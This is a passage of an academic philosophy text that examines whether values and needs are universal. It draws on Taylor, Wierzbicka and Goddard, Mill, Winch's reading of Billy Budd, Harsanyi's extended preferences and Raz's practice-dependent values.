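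The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor tried to avoid this result in *Understanding and ethnocentricity*. He thought the right language for understanding another society is a "language of perspicuous contrast", which is neither ours nor theirs. The interpreter has to build this language, and it should present both ways of life as alternative answers to something people in both societies face. Either society may then learn that its account of itself was inadequate.

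Evans-Pritchard's successors asked whether a Zande rite for the crops was a failed technique or a symbolic expression of the farmers' place in the world. Taylor thought that both answers imposed a modern distinction. Modern Europeans separate controlling nature from expressing how they stand towards it, while the Azande did both in a single act. Once we can state this contrast, we can describe the rite without treating it as only a failed technique or only a symbol. We can also ask what Europeans gained by separating the two (a good deal of control over nature) and what they lost. Taylor has mentioned Montesquieu as a model for this kind of comparison. Montesquieu held that every form of government has a mainspring, which is virtue in a republic and honour in a monarchy. The term "mainspring" is specific to neither, so we can use it to describe how they differ.

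To build a language of contrast for Banerjee and Jayanti, we might ask how much a person may decide without consulting her relatives, and how much relatives may expect of one another without asking. Jayanti's life scores high on the first question and low on the second, and the life Banerjee admires scores the reverse. Neither description contains an insult such as "selfish". Banerjee might still object that "decide without consulting her relatives" implies that decisions belong to one person, when in his view a family makes them together. We would then have to revise the wording and ask again.

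Giving Banerjee a say in the wording matters more than Taylor's account may allow. *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations* criticizes Taylor for treating the people being interpreted as passive and leaving the interpreting to historians and anthropologists, despite his emphasis on conversation. The Azande, for example, had no chance to comment on Winch's interpretation of them.

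The parties also may not accept the result. Taylor himself raises this problem in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*. We explain shame by mentioning shameful situations and the wish to hide, but we have to mention shame to explain what makes a situation shameful. Taylor admits that if a reader doesn't see how these fit together, we can only offer more interpretation of the same kind. The interpreter may eventually have to give up.

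### Sixty-five simple meanings

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard think we can escape this circle by ending all definitions in the same set of basic meanings. They claim to have found about 65 of these, which they call semantic primes, that nobody can define in simpler terms and that people can express in every language. The list includes "I", "someone", "good", "bad", "want", "know", "feel", "do", "because" and "not". They claim that people already share a language for comparing ways of life, while Taylor wants to build a new one for each comparison.

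Their method is to paraphrase a word using only primes, or words that primes can define. Wierzbicka did this for the Japanese word *amae* in *Understanding Cultures Through Their Key Words* (1997). The psychiatrist Takeo Doi had made the word famous as a key to Japanese life. It describes a pleasant reliance on another person's indulgence, like that of a small child on its mother. Doi recalled that the mother of one of his patients, who had been talking to him in English, switched to Japanese to say that her child had not shown much *amae*. She told him that there was no way to say it in English. Slightly reworded, Wierzbicka's explanation of what it is for X to feel *amae* towards Y is:

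1. X thinks something like this about Y:
2. "When Y thinks about me, Y feels something good.
3. Y wants to do good things for me.
4. Y can do good things for me.
5. When I am near Y, nothing bad can happen to me.
6. I don't have to do anything to make this so.
7. I want to be near Y."
8. Because of this, X feels something good.

Without the sixth line, the definition would also fit trust in a kind employer whose favours one has to earn. The English word "dependence" partly overlaps with *amae* in meaning, but it suggests weakness, and nothing in these eight lines does. The definition also doesn't describe *amae* as good. To record that many Japanese people think it is, Wierzbicka and Goddard would add a separate statement, such as "many people here think that it is good if someone feels like this". An American who thinks that adults should outgrow *amae* could accept both the definition and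 the added statement.

Other linguists doubt that the primes are universal. *The Myth of Language Universals* (Evans and Levinson, 2009) reports that Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has no word or construction for "if", one of the 65 primes. Wierzbicka and Goddard usually reply that the seemingly missing meaning is one sense of a word that has several. In Yankunytjatjara, another Australian language, the same verb means both "think" and "hear", and Goddard argues that these are separate senses because they take different grammatical constructions. This argument is fair because the grammatical evidence does not depend on the theory. But if linguists assume a hidden extra sense whenever a prime seems to be missing, no evidence could count against the list. Claims about universal needs can be empty for the same reason. The list has also grown from 14 meanings in 1972, which suggests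 that its proponents revise it in response to evidence, but also that it may not be finished.

Critics also complain that there is no fixed procedure for writing these definitions, so two linguists may paraphrase the same word differently and have no agreed way to choose between their versions. The definition of *amae* may also be too broad, since it seems to fit American toddlers as well as Japanese ones. That breadth is consistent with Doi's view that people everywhere have the feeling and Japanese just has a convenient word for it. If he was right, the lack of a word in a language is poor evidence that its speakers lack the corresponding value.

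The eight lines may not convey the point of the word in McDowell's sense, since they don't explain when a grown man may show *amae* towards his boss, or when it becomes childish. One could test this by giving the definition to people who know no Japanese, asking them about new cases, and comparing their answers with those of Japanese speakers. If they did badly, the definition would have translated the word without enabling them to understand it.

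### Describing without agreeing

Neither Davidson's argument nor Taylor's method shows that a single vocabulary covers everybody. Davidson warned against concluding that all mankind shares one conceptual scheme, because he thought that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being one either. Each of Taylor's languages of contrast serves only two societies, and terms that suit Bengalis and Americans may be useless for comparing Bengalis with the Azande. The evidence therefore best supports a modest form of the first universal claim: for any two peoples, somebody with enough patience could find or build terms that describe the values of both. If the semantic primes survived the objections, they would support the stronger claim that one vocabulary covers everybody, but only with words as thin as "good" and "bad". Philosophers dispute whether people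 who apply such words to very different things mean the same by them.

Even the strong form would not imply that people agree. Banerjee's view, put in Wierzbicka and Goddard's style, is "It is good if old people live in the same place as their children." Jayanti might say, "It is not always good if old people live in the same place as their children." Apart from a few words like "children", which would need their own definitions, both sentences use vocabulary that is supposed to exist in every language. Banerjee and Jayanti can tell that they disagree because they understand each other completely.

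## Individuality and the good of a particular person

If what is good for a person depends on what that person is like, Banerjee and Jayanti could understand each other completely, disagree about how to live, and both be right. Living with relatives might be good for him and bad for her. People call this individuality, but they also use the word to mean being different from others, living by one's own judgement, or having a good that no general description captures. In the last sense, a complete list of what people like Jayanti need would still leave out something she needs.

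A person can have one of these without the others. A widow whose sons have emigrated might live as unusually as Jayanti only because she has no alternative. Someone who compares several ways of life and chooses the most common one is living by her own judgement, even though she lives just as her neighbours do. Jethima's household in Kolkata is typical, yet her good may depend on one particular granddaughter. A universal account can easily include differences between people, or a need that everybody has to choose for herself, but it is harder to include a good that no general description captures.

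### Mill's argument from different natures

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), was mainly defending people's freedom to live by their own judgement. He borrowed his ideal from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, who thought that the proper end of a human being was to develop all his powers into a harmonious whole. Humboldt believed that this required freedom and a variety of situations. Mill's argument runs roughly as follows:

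1. People differ in what pleases them, what hurts them and how their surroundings affect them.
2. So the conditions in which one person grows can stunt another.
3. People find out what a way of life is worth, and whom it suits, by trying it.
4. So people should be free to make "experiments of living", provided they don't harm others.

Mill points out that a man cannot get boots that fit unless somebody makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and asks whether it is easier to fit him with a life. He also compares people to plants, which cannot all thrive in the same climate.

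Mill treated custom as evidence of what others have learned from experience, so he did not think people should ignore it. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the way of life they found may suit ordinary people but not a particular person. And even if a custom suits him, he develops no judgement by following it merely because it is the custom.

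The last reason is quite different from the others. If people lacked only knowledge of which life suited them, a wise friend could choose for them. Mill rules this out because he thinks judgement grows only with use. He even says that a reasonably sensible person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". This seems too strong, since sensible people sometimes arrange their lives badly, though the fact that a life is a person's own may still count in its favour.

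Mill's argument about the differences between people relies on two universal claims, that everybody's powers develop through use and that everybody does better in a life that fits them. Similarly, a cactus and a fern both need water, but in different amounts, and a botanist can explain why. Mill could be wrong about what people share. The psychological studies of autonomy found that well-being goes more consistently with acting willingly than with deciding for oneself, and a woman can willingly follow a custom she has never questioned. Mill was also wrong about some of the differences. He thought that in "the whole East" custom settled everything and almost nobody thought of resisting it, which is hard to reconcile with the wide variation in values within countries.

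Van Norden, in *Anthropocentric Realism about Values*, also thinks that different lives suit different people. Given their aptitudes and characters, it may be better for one man to become an FBI agent and another a professor, though neither life is better in itself. He compares value to poison. Pure carbon dioxide is poisonous to humans but not to plants, whatever any person or culture believes. Facts about an individual, such as a diabetic's need for insulin, can be objective in the same way. But that need still falls under a general rule, that everyone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin. Peter Winch thought that some moral decisions do not fall under any such rule.

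### Captain Vere's decision

Herman Melville's novella *Billy Budd* takes place on a British warship in 1797, shortly after two naval mutinies. John Claggart, the master-at-arms, falsely accuses a popular young sailor, Billy Budd, of plotting mutiny. Budd stammers and cannot answer, so he hits Claggart and kills him. The captain, Edward Vere, believes Budd is innocent at heart, but the law of mutiny requires a death sentence. Vere concludes that he must condemn Budd and does so.

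Many philosophers think that a moral judgement commits the person who makes it to a general principle. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, sets out R. M. Hare's version of this view. For Hare, a judgement about an action is moral only if the person making it accepts a universal principle that, together with the non-moral facts, implies that judgement. On this view, if Vere ought to condemn Budd, anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances ought to do the same.

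In "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), Winch disagreed. He thought that in Vere's place he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Budd, but he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. On his view, he and Vere could both take seriously the demands of naval law and the wrong of killing an innocent man, and reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. Part of what each finds out in deciding is about himself. Winch did not think that believing an act is right makes it right, and he regarded cases like Vere's as exceptions.

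The example supports Winch only if he and Vere agree about what matters. Thomas (1997), in *Values Reasons and Perspectives*, finds it unclear whether they judge on the same basis. If Vere gives military law more weight than Winch does, this may be an ordinary disagreement in which somebody is wrong.

Another possibility is that morality doesn't settle the case. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) argues that Winch's examples fail to prove his point, because people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory gives no answer. One could then say that Vere was free to condemn Budd or to refuse, much as Joseph Raz thought that reason permits a career in law or in music. This would explain why neither Vere nor Winch chooses wrongly. But Vere thinks he has to condemn Budd, and Winch thinks he himself would have had to refuse, so on this reading both are mistaken about what they must do.

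Cockburn (2026), in *The Interchanges to Which Our Moral Utterances Belong*, raises a further difficulty about how much of himself Winch should take with him when he imagines himself in Vere's place. If he takes nothing, he becomes Vere and does what Vere did. If he takes everything, a twentieth-century philosopher who has never commanded a ship has to decide the case, and that is no longer Vere's situation. To choose what to take, Winch must already have a view about which features of the situation matter morally. Cockburn accepts that asking "What would I do?" can help people think about somebody else's decision, but denies that the question can be the basis for judging that decision.

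### What a person cannot help caring about

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an account of the kind of "could not" that Winch had in mind. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other. He was physically able to recant but could not bring himself to do it. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. An addict may also be unable to resist a desire, but he may wish to be free of it, whereas someone under volitional necessity endorses what constrains her. Frankfurt described a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she cannot go through with it. She discovers how much she cares about the child, and she does not want to care less.

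People differ in what they cannot help caring about, and they cannot change this just by deciding to. Frankfurt's account is therefore a natural explanation of how Vere and Winch could face the same facts and find different acts impossible.

But the things people cannot help caring about are not always good for them, or for anyone else. Frankfurt's example is someone who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Avoiding the cracks is important to him because he cares about it, but it isn't worth caring about. An officer who cared only about discipline might find that he had to hang sailors for trivial offences, and hardly anyone would say he was right to. If Vere was right, it was partly because naval law in wartime deserves serious concern. That is a general judgement, which Winch or anyone else can make.

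Frankfurt also thought that people who love someone cannot accept a substitute for that person. Another girl could not replace Jethima's granddaughter, even if she had the same age, temperament and sense of humour and was just as fond of Jethima. So a list of the granddaughter's qualities would not fully describe what Jethima would lose if the family moved away.

This is the best case for a good that no general description captures, but a universal theory can partly accommodate it. The theory can include the claim that people suffer serious harm when they lose those they love. This applies to Jethima because of a girl whom the theory does not mention. Similarly, a law that parents must support their children requires each parent to support particular children without naming them. The description that fits Jethima's case is of a relationship ("a child she has helped to bring up"), not a set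 of qualities. Some philosophers think that commitments like hers also create reasons, which would be another way for one person's good to differ from another's.

### Rules with one instance

Defenders of universal principles can make a similar reply about Vere. *Universalizability in Moral Judgments* accepts that Vere's character matters but counts its relevant features as part of the case, so anyone with those features in that situation ought to do what Vere did. A bystander who lacks them can say that Vere was right and that he himself would have acted differently. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* maintains that nobody has refuted Winch, but this reply seems to remove most of what is surprising in his conclusion.

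We can too easily write a general rule that fits Vere. If we describe him in complete detail, down to his memories and the sound of his voice, the rule is "Anyone exactly like Vere, in exactly this situation, ought to condemn Budd." It is general in form, but it has only ever applied to one person. We could also write such a rule for Winch, for the officer who hangs men for trivial offences, or for somebody who decides by tossing a coin. Because we can always produce such a rule after the event, whatever the person did, it gives us no reason to think that he did the right thing.

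A rule can have content even if it has only one instance. Perhaps only one moon in the universe has exactly the mass of ours, but we can still use the law of gravity to calculate how strongly it pulls on the sea, because we know how the pull would change if the mass were different. Similarly, a rule about Vere has content if it specifies which of his features matter and what would follow if they changed. One such rule might be that an officer who has sworn to uphold the law, and who sincerely believes that leniency would cause a mutiny, ought to condemn Budd. This rule would apply to other captains, and it implies that Vere should have spared Budd if he had not expected a mutiny. It also implies that Winch was wrong about himself if he had taken the same oath and held the same belief.

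If we then add features until the rule no longer applies to Winch, we need a reason to think each one matters, other than that it gives the answer we want. Sometimes we will have one, since a man who has devoted his life to the navy may owe it more than a conscript does. But if the only remaining difference is that one man finds he must condemn Budd and the other finds he cannot, the rule is only that each should do what he finds he must. Winch could accept that rule, but it would not have helped either man decide, because each could learn which kind of man he was only by deciding.

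### One formula for everybody

Some economists tried to make individual differences universal in the same way, by including whatever makes people different in the description of what they get. George Stigler and Gary Becker did something like this with tastes and skills. Kenneth Arrow suggested counting the ability to enjoy wines and tell them apart as one of a person's goods, along with the wine. John Harsanyi gave the most detailed version in 1977.

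Harsanyi wanted to compare how well off different people are using only their preferences. Jethima and Jayanti each have preferences among their own possible lives, but we can't tell from those preferences which of them is better off. So he considered what economists call extended preferences. These are preferences between living in one set of circumstances with one person's traits and living in another set with someone else's. If everybody had the same extended preferences, they could serve as a common standard.

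Harsanyi argued that people's deepest preferences are the same and that only their traits differ. People's preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing. If *x* is a person's circumstances and *r* is a full list of the traits and causes that shape her preferences, then a single formula, *U*(*x*, *r*), should give everyone's preferences. Any two people with the same *r* would have the same preferences.

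The two lives from the earlier discussion of comparability make a simple example. Life A has 3 units of company and 1 of control, and life B has 1 of company and 3 of control. Let *r* be the weight a woman gives to company, and suppose that this is two thirds for Jethima and one third for Jayanti. One formula then covers both:

*U* = *r* × company + (1 − *r*) × control

The first column comes from this formula. We divide each woman's scores by her *r* to get the second column and by 1 − *r* to get the third.

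| Person and life | *U* | *U* divided by *r* | *U* divided by 1 − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jethima in A | 2.33 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Jethima in B | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Jayanti in A | 1.67 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Jayanti in B | 2.33 | 7 | 3.5 |

In every column Jethima prefers A and Jayanti prefers B, because dividing all of one woman's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But it does change how the two women compare. In the first column, they are equally well off when each has the life she prefers. In the second, Jayanti is better off than Jethima even when both have A, which only Jethima prefers. In the third, Jethima is better off than Jayanti even when both have B, which only Jayanti prefers. The women's preferences give us no reason to choose one column over another.

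Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, uses this sort of rescaling to show where Harsanyi went wrong. In the formula, the women have preferences about company and control, while *r* is a cause of those preferences. Broome marks the difference by writing *U*(*x*; *r*), with a semicolon instead of a comma. Suppose people give more weight to comfort and less to excitement as they age. In one formula that represents this, the score of somebody who has more comfort than excitement rises with age. This does not mean that she likes getting older, because the formula describes a different set of preferences at each age and contains no preference about age itself.

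So one formula can apply to everybody even if there is no preference that everybody shares. Broome says that he would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. Even if both know exactly what caused their preferences, Broome will still value knowledge more than luxury when he compares the two lives. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought that moving the causes into the description would leave everyone with identical preferences. Broome calls this a fantasy, because thinking about a cause does not free a person from its influence.

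Broome finds a better argument combined with this one. If Jethima took on all of Jayanti's traits, nothing of Jethima would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Jayanti. The same is true of anyone else in Jethima's place. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must therefore all have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people always prefer what is better for them. People make mistakes, and he doubts that even rational and well-informed people would agree, since they can reasonably give different weights to different goods. He still thinks that we can compare how well off people are. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he treats the failure of the theory as a reason to reject the idea that preferences are our only evidence of well-being.

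### Preferences about being somebody else

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether Jethima would prefer to be Jayanti, even though she could not possibly be. We understand someone who says he would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus, and a person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay ill. But they agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and they find another problem even if we can combine those preferences into one ranking.

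Suppose that everybody, including both women, thinks that it is better to be sociable if one lives alone, since one will make friends, and better to be independent-minded if one lives in a crowded household, since one won't feel smothered. They would then rather be Jethima living alone than Jayanti living alone, and rather be Jayanti living with family than Jethima living with family. A theory that respects both these shared preferences and each woman's preferences about her own life has to say that:

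- Jethima with her family is better off than Jethima alone, because she prefers it.
- Jethima alone is better off than Jayanti alone, because everybody prefers it.
- Jayanti alone is better off than Jayanti with her family, because she prefers it.
- Jayanti with her family is better off than Jethima with hers, because everybody prefers it.

The list is circular, so it implies that Jethima with her family would be better off than herself. Each woman's preferences are consistent. Jethima would rather live with family whichever of the two women she was, and Jayanti would rather live alone whichever she was. The circle arises because they disagree about which way of living would be better for each of them.

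Harsanyi avoided this by assuming that everyone who imagines being Jayanti accepts Jayanti's own preferences about her life. Greaves and Lederman see no good reason to think that people do this. An academic might think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic with those values unsatisfied than a banker with them satisfied.

They conclude that the theory has only three options, all bad. First, it can let rational people disagree in this way, but then it must sometimes overrule people's preferences about their own lives. Second, it can require that nobody's rational preferences contradict the facts about who is better off. Two lives are then incomparable whenever two rational people disagree about them, and in a whole country some people will disagree about almost any pair. Third, it can require rational preferences to match those facts exactly. Everyone then agrees,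 but the theory has used the facts about well-being to define the preferences that were supposed to explain those facts.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that people who want to base well-being on preferences try another approach, such as comparing how high a life comes in each person's own ranking or how strongly each person wants it. If A and B are the only lives to rank, comparing positions implies that Jethima in A and Jayanti in B are equally well off, as in the first column of the table. Greaves and Lederman, like Broome, do not doubt that some people are better off than others.

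### A common form without a common content

Harsanyi's formula is still useful once we stop treating it as a preference that everyone shares, because it gives a common form for describing what is good for different people, given their circumstances and traits. We can use it to say exactly how Jethima and Jayanti differ, and to predict what Jethima would prefer if her weight on company fell below a half. This supports the claim that we can describe all people's values in the same terms, but not that people share needs, weights or ways of meeting their needs, because *r* can include any of these differences.

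The formula can also be as empty as the rule about people exactly like Vere. If *r* includes everything about Jethima, the formula fits only her, and we can adjust it to match whatever she does. It has content only if a few traits predict what suits many different people and we can measure those traits without looking at the choice we want to explain. Researchers have found some traits like this for the body. For example, an optician takes the same few measurements of every customer's eyes and uses them to make lenses that may suit nobody else. Nobody has a comparable list for whole lives, and a person may discover some of the traits that matter, such as what she cannot bring herself to do, only when she has to choose.

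## Creation of new values and needs

Even if we knew every trait that determines what suits people now, we would not know what might suit them in the future. Nobody in 1500 could have discovered that a life in opera suited them, because opera did not exist. Composers in Florence wrote the first operas around 1600, and many people have since made opera central to their lives.

A list of universal needs can include a need to create, as Max-Neef's matrix does, but it cannot include everything that people will create. Usually this doesn't matter. A new song is just another song, and we can judge it as we judge other songs. But occasionally people create a new kind of thing, with its own ways of being good or bad. This is the basis of an argument that no list of values can be complete:

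1. Some goods exist only once there is a practice that sustains them. Nobody could play a brilliant game of chess before there was chess.
2. Nobody can list all the practices that people will develop in future. Anyone who could have described opera fully in 1500 would more or less have invented it.
3. So any list of values that we draw up now will leave some out.

### Values that depend on practices

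Raz (2001) defends the first premise in *The Practice of Value*. He holds that some values exist only if a social practice sustains them now or did in the past. A practice sustains a value if people act roughly as they would if they understood the value, and do so because they think it worthwhile, even if they are wrong about why it is. For example, monks who sang only to please God could have sustained the excellence of plainchant even if there is no God.

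Raz argues that we cannot understand what an opera is without knowing something about what makes one good, for example that the words and music add to each other's meaning. So the people who created opera also created a standard for judging it. He asks whether it makes sense to think that Joseph Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a kind of excellence that nobody had noticed before.

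Some people would say that Haydn discovered the string quartet's kind of excellence, since perhaps it was always true that four string players would sound wonderful if they played like that. Raz accepts something similar about mountains, which he thinks were beautiful before anyone had the concepts to appreciate them, but he finds it much less natural to talk about quartets this way. It is hard to say who is right, but the argument from creation holds either way. Nobody could have put Haydn's kind of excellence on a list of values in 1700, either because nobody knew about it or because it did not yet exist.

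These values can only come into existence through a practice, but they can outlast it. The Athenians stopped holding their dramatic festivals long ago, but we can still read the tragedies and see how good they are. People can even forget a value and rediscover it from records.

This is one reason why Raz is not a relativist. He thinks that once a value exists, it applies everywhere, including in societies that don't recognise it. He also denies that a practice is enough to make something good. The practices that make close friendship possible also make it possible to betray a friend, and people can admire things that are worthless. Duellists, for example, had elaborate standards for a good duel, but Raz's theory allows us to conclude that there was never anything good about killing a man over an insult. The theory doesn't help us tell which new practices have produced something valuable,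 so we would have to decide whether duelling did by ordinary argument.

Raz says that four kinds of value can exist without social practices: simple pleasures of the senses, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, and many values, such as freedom and justice, that enable people to pursue other things. He thinks people can be free without anyone realising it. Much of what theorists count as universal needs belongs to these groups or is a means of survival, like food and shelter. The argument from creation is therefore a bigger problem for lists of what is worth pursuing than for lists of needs. But Raz adds that there would be little point in being free if there were nothing worthwhile to do. He thinks the things that give life meaning, such as being a teacher or a doctor, depend on social practices, whereas nobody finds meaning just in not being a murderer.

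### Whether general headings are enough

People who draw up lists of human values and needs can reply that their lists already cover new goods. Chess is a form of play and achievement, opera is a form of beauty, and whatever people invent next will probably fit under one of these headings too.

Raz can accept much of this reply, since he thinks that specific values combine more general ones and that a general value can take forms nobody has thought of yet. But a general heading such as "achievement" does not tell us what makes something good of its kind. Before the late fifteenth century, the queen was one of the weakest pieces in chess. When players gave the queen its modern long moves, quick attacks on the king became much easier. Playing well then meant something different, although the word "achievement" described it equally well before and after the change.

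Standards for the same value, such as beauty, can conflict. Raz points out that the features that make a church an excellent Byzantine church would make it a bad Gothic one. Both kinds can be beautiful, but someone who knew only that beauty was good could not work out either standard. Similarly, Raz says that a romantic comedy is good partly because of the special way it combines generosity about people with good plotting, though other plays and films may be just as generous and just as well plotted.

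A new standard may combine values under the existing headings without adding a basic value, just as a new recipe can use familiar ingredients. Someone who could fully explain why an opera is good by mentioning beauty, skill and insight would not need to call operatic excellence a basic value. Raz would say that this explanation leaves out how the opera combines them. He seems to be right, but a new combination is a modest sort of novelty. To show that the headings are incomplete, one would have to find a new good that none of them explains even in part, and it is hard to think of one from the past few centuries.

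The recipes matter more if the list is meant to help people decide how to live. A prince in 1500 who wanted to promote beauty could not have learned from the word "beauty" that he should pay for an opera house. Raz also thinks that nobody fully understands a general value, such as friendship, without knowing the specific forms it takes. If so, people learn more about a value on the list each time they develop a new form of it. One set of terms might therefore be broad enough to cover all human values, past and future, but people would have to keep adding narrower terms to describe their practices well.

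### Whether one person can create a value

Raz thinks that new goods take shape only through many people's repeated actions, and that the result is usually quite different from what revolutionaries had in mind. Change can also happen without anyone noticing. A variation may become the norm, or people may settle on one of several interpretations of a value that were equally good before.

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that individuals could create new values. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he wrote that nature has no value in itself and that people gave things whatever value they now have. But his most detailed example of creating values is about a group. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he claimed that ancient nobles called themselves good and the people beneath them bad. Out of resentment, he argued, the weak then began to call the nobles evil and to treat their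 own patience and humility as virtues. Nietzsche considered this a real creation of values, though he deplored many of its effects.

The main objection is that if people make things valuable just by valuing them, they cannot be mistaken about what is valuable, and it is unclear why one created value would be better than another. Yet Nietzsche clearly thinks some are better, since he attacks values he sees as hostile to life and praises those that express strength. If everyone has reason to accept this standard, there is at least one value that nobody created. But if Nietzsche created it, a humble Christian can ignore his criticism. Scholars disagree about how he would have answered. A more plausible view is that people create new ways of valuing things, and that these can be better or worse for reasons nobody created.

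Ruth Chang, who thinks that options in hard cases can be "on a par", makes a more limited claim about what a person can create. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines that you have been dating Harry for a while and he needs a kidney. If you commit yourself to him, you may gain a special reason to give him one of yours. Chang thinks you create this reason by willing that his need count as a reason for you. She compares this to stipulating that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", after which you can complain that a paper isn't glig. Such a commitment is not a promise, because nobody else has to know about it; in Chang's example, you could commit yourself to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room.

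You can create such a reason only when your existing reasons leave something unsettled. Neither option may be better, even though the two are not equally good, or your reasons may favour one option without settling by how much. In the second case, a created reason can narrow the gap between the options but cannot change which one is better. If you are about to develop a cancer vaccine, and the anaesthetic for donating a kidney to Harry would make you less creative, your other reasons may favour keeping the kidney. If they do, you should keep it even if you are committed to Harry. Similarly, a gangster cannot make it right to shoot his rival in the kneecaps by willing a reason to do it.

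On Chang's account, people create reasons, but they seem to create them from values that already exist. Harry's illness was already bad, and your commitment only changed what it gave you reason to do. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) uses created reasons to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. Created reasons could also explain why Jethima has most reason to live with her family and Jayanti to live alone. If the two lives are on a par, each woman may have settled the matter for herself by committing to one of them.

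Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, objects that a real reason must be one that a person can fail to act on. Suppose a woman commits herself to learning the piano and then stops practising. If her reason depends entirely on her will, perhaps she has just withdrawn her commitment and not failed at anything. Chang accepts that people can withdraw commitments, but says that doing so may still have serious consequences for them because others have come to rely on them. This doesn't apply to the pianist, since nobody is relying on her. Chang could say that she is still committed and is only being lazy. This must sometimes be true, but we would need a way to tell laziness from a change of mind. Schaab thinks that people who make a commitment hold themselves accountable, and so have an obligation to themselves. Jason Kay, in *The Normative Insignificance of the Will*,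 rejects Chang's starting point. He agrees that being a committed gardener makes some practical difference, but denies that the commitment itself adds a further reason to garden.

People can also acquire new values without deciding to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not learn in any other way and change what they care about. One of her main examples is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to have one cannot know what it will be like to love that child, and her priorities may be quite different afterwards. Paul argues that she therefore cannot choose in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for her. In Paul's view, she can instead decide whether she wants to find out who she would become.

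It is unclear whether a new mother creates a value or discovers one. Her child would be worth loving even if she never noticed, but she helps create the relationship between them. An experience can also change what people want without showing them anything of value, as addiction does. Paul imagines people who become vampires and are all glad that they did. Their gladness is weak evidence that being a vampire is better, because the change may have altered what they want. For the same reason, a deprived person's contentment is weak evidence that they have enough.

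Critics of Paul usually object that the woman could learn from others who have had the experience, by talking to mothers who are like her or looking at surveys of how parents fare. Paul replies that this evidence does not tell her what motherhood would be like for her. That is true, but people often have to decide based on what happened to others, and Mill's experiments in living would be much less useful if they could not. In any case, Paul's argument is about what one person can foresee. Most lists of human goods already include family life, so Paul's example does not show that the lists are incomplete, though it may show that some people cannot fully understand what is on them.

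### How needs grow

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels claimed in *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46) that satisfying a need and acquiring the tools to do so leads to new needs. Marx later wrote that the hunger people satisfy by eating cooked meat with a knife and fork is different from the hunger they satisfy by tearing at raw meat with their hands and teeth.

Some of these new needs are really wants. A person used to cooked meat may find raw meat disgusting, but she would suffer serious harm only if she went without food. Tools can create needs in the stricter sense. Suppose farmers begin to use ploughs, and their village grows until they can no longer feed everyone by digging with spades. If the ploughs break and nobody can mend them, people will go hungry, although their great-grandparents managed without ploughs.

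Max-Neef thinks that economic goods change with fashion and satisfiers with history, but that fundamental needs change much more slowly. He suggests that the need for freedom appeared late. This could mean that captivity did early humans no serious harm, or that it harmed them before they had any idea of freedom, in which case they already needed freedom and only the idea came late. We have no good way to find out, since we can learn little from bones and stone tools about whether a captive was miserable. He also suggests that a need for transcendence may become universal. Some people may be seriously harmed if they have no sense of anything beyond ordinary life, but others seem to do well without one. For the need to become universal, people who do well without that sense would have to start being harmed by its absence, and it is not obvious what would cause that.

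A need can spread far more quickly when the harm of going without something depends on what other people do. In a village where nobody reads, a woman who cannot read is at no disadvantage. She makes agreements aloud, in front of witnesses. Once landlords, banks and clinics put everything in writing, she may sign away her land without knowing it or give her child the wrong dose of medicine. She now needs to be able to read, whether or not she wants to, because she is likely to suffer serious harm if she can't.

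Max-Neef would probably call literacy a new satisfier instead, since he counts education as a satisfier of the need for understanding. Doyal and Gough could say that the woman always needed to take part in her society, and that this now requires reading. We can test whether she needs literacy itself by asking whether anything could replace it. A trustworthy neighbour could read her letters to her, or a phone could read them aloud. If that protected her just as well, she would not need to read for herself. But the neighbour would learn about her private affairs and might be away when an urgent letter came, so she would have less control over her life than a woman who could read.

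Literacy can be both a new need and a new satisfier. It may always have been true that people whose society does its business in writing need to be able to read, or to have reliable help with reading. This rule applies to everyone, as the rule about insulin does, but for most of history hardly anybody lived in such a society. Defenders of universal needs can therefore accept that people acquire new needs over time, provided that these follow from older needs and new circumstances, as literacy does. But nobody could have predicted the need for literacy before writing existed, so people will have to revise any list of needs that is detailed enough to guide policy. Gough's list of intermediate needs avoids this problem by including only "appropriate" education, which leaves each generation to decide what is appropriate.

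A woman who learns to read so that nobody can cheat her may find that she loves novels. She had no need for them before, and would not have missed them if nobody had ever written one. Her need to protect herself from being cheated explains why she had to learn to read, but not what is good about a novel.

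## Disagreement about values

A woman who loves novels may call them worthwhile, while her neighbour calls them a waste of time. If she means that they are absorbing and he means that they won't help her earn a living, both may be right. They would then disagree no more than two people who use "bank" for different things, yet they do seem to disagree. People can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing, and the more their values differ, the less obvious it is that they are.

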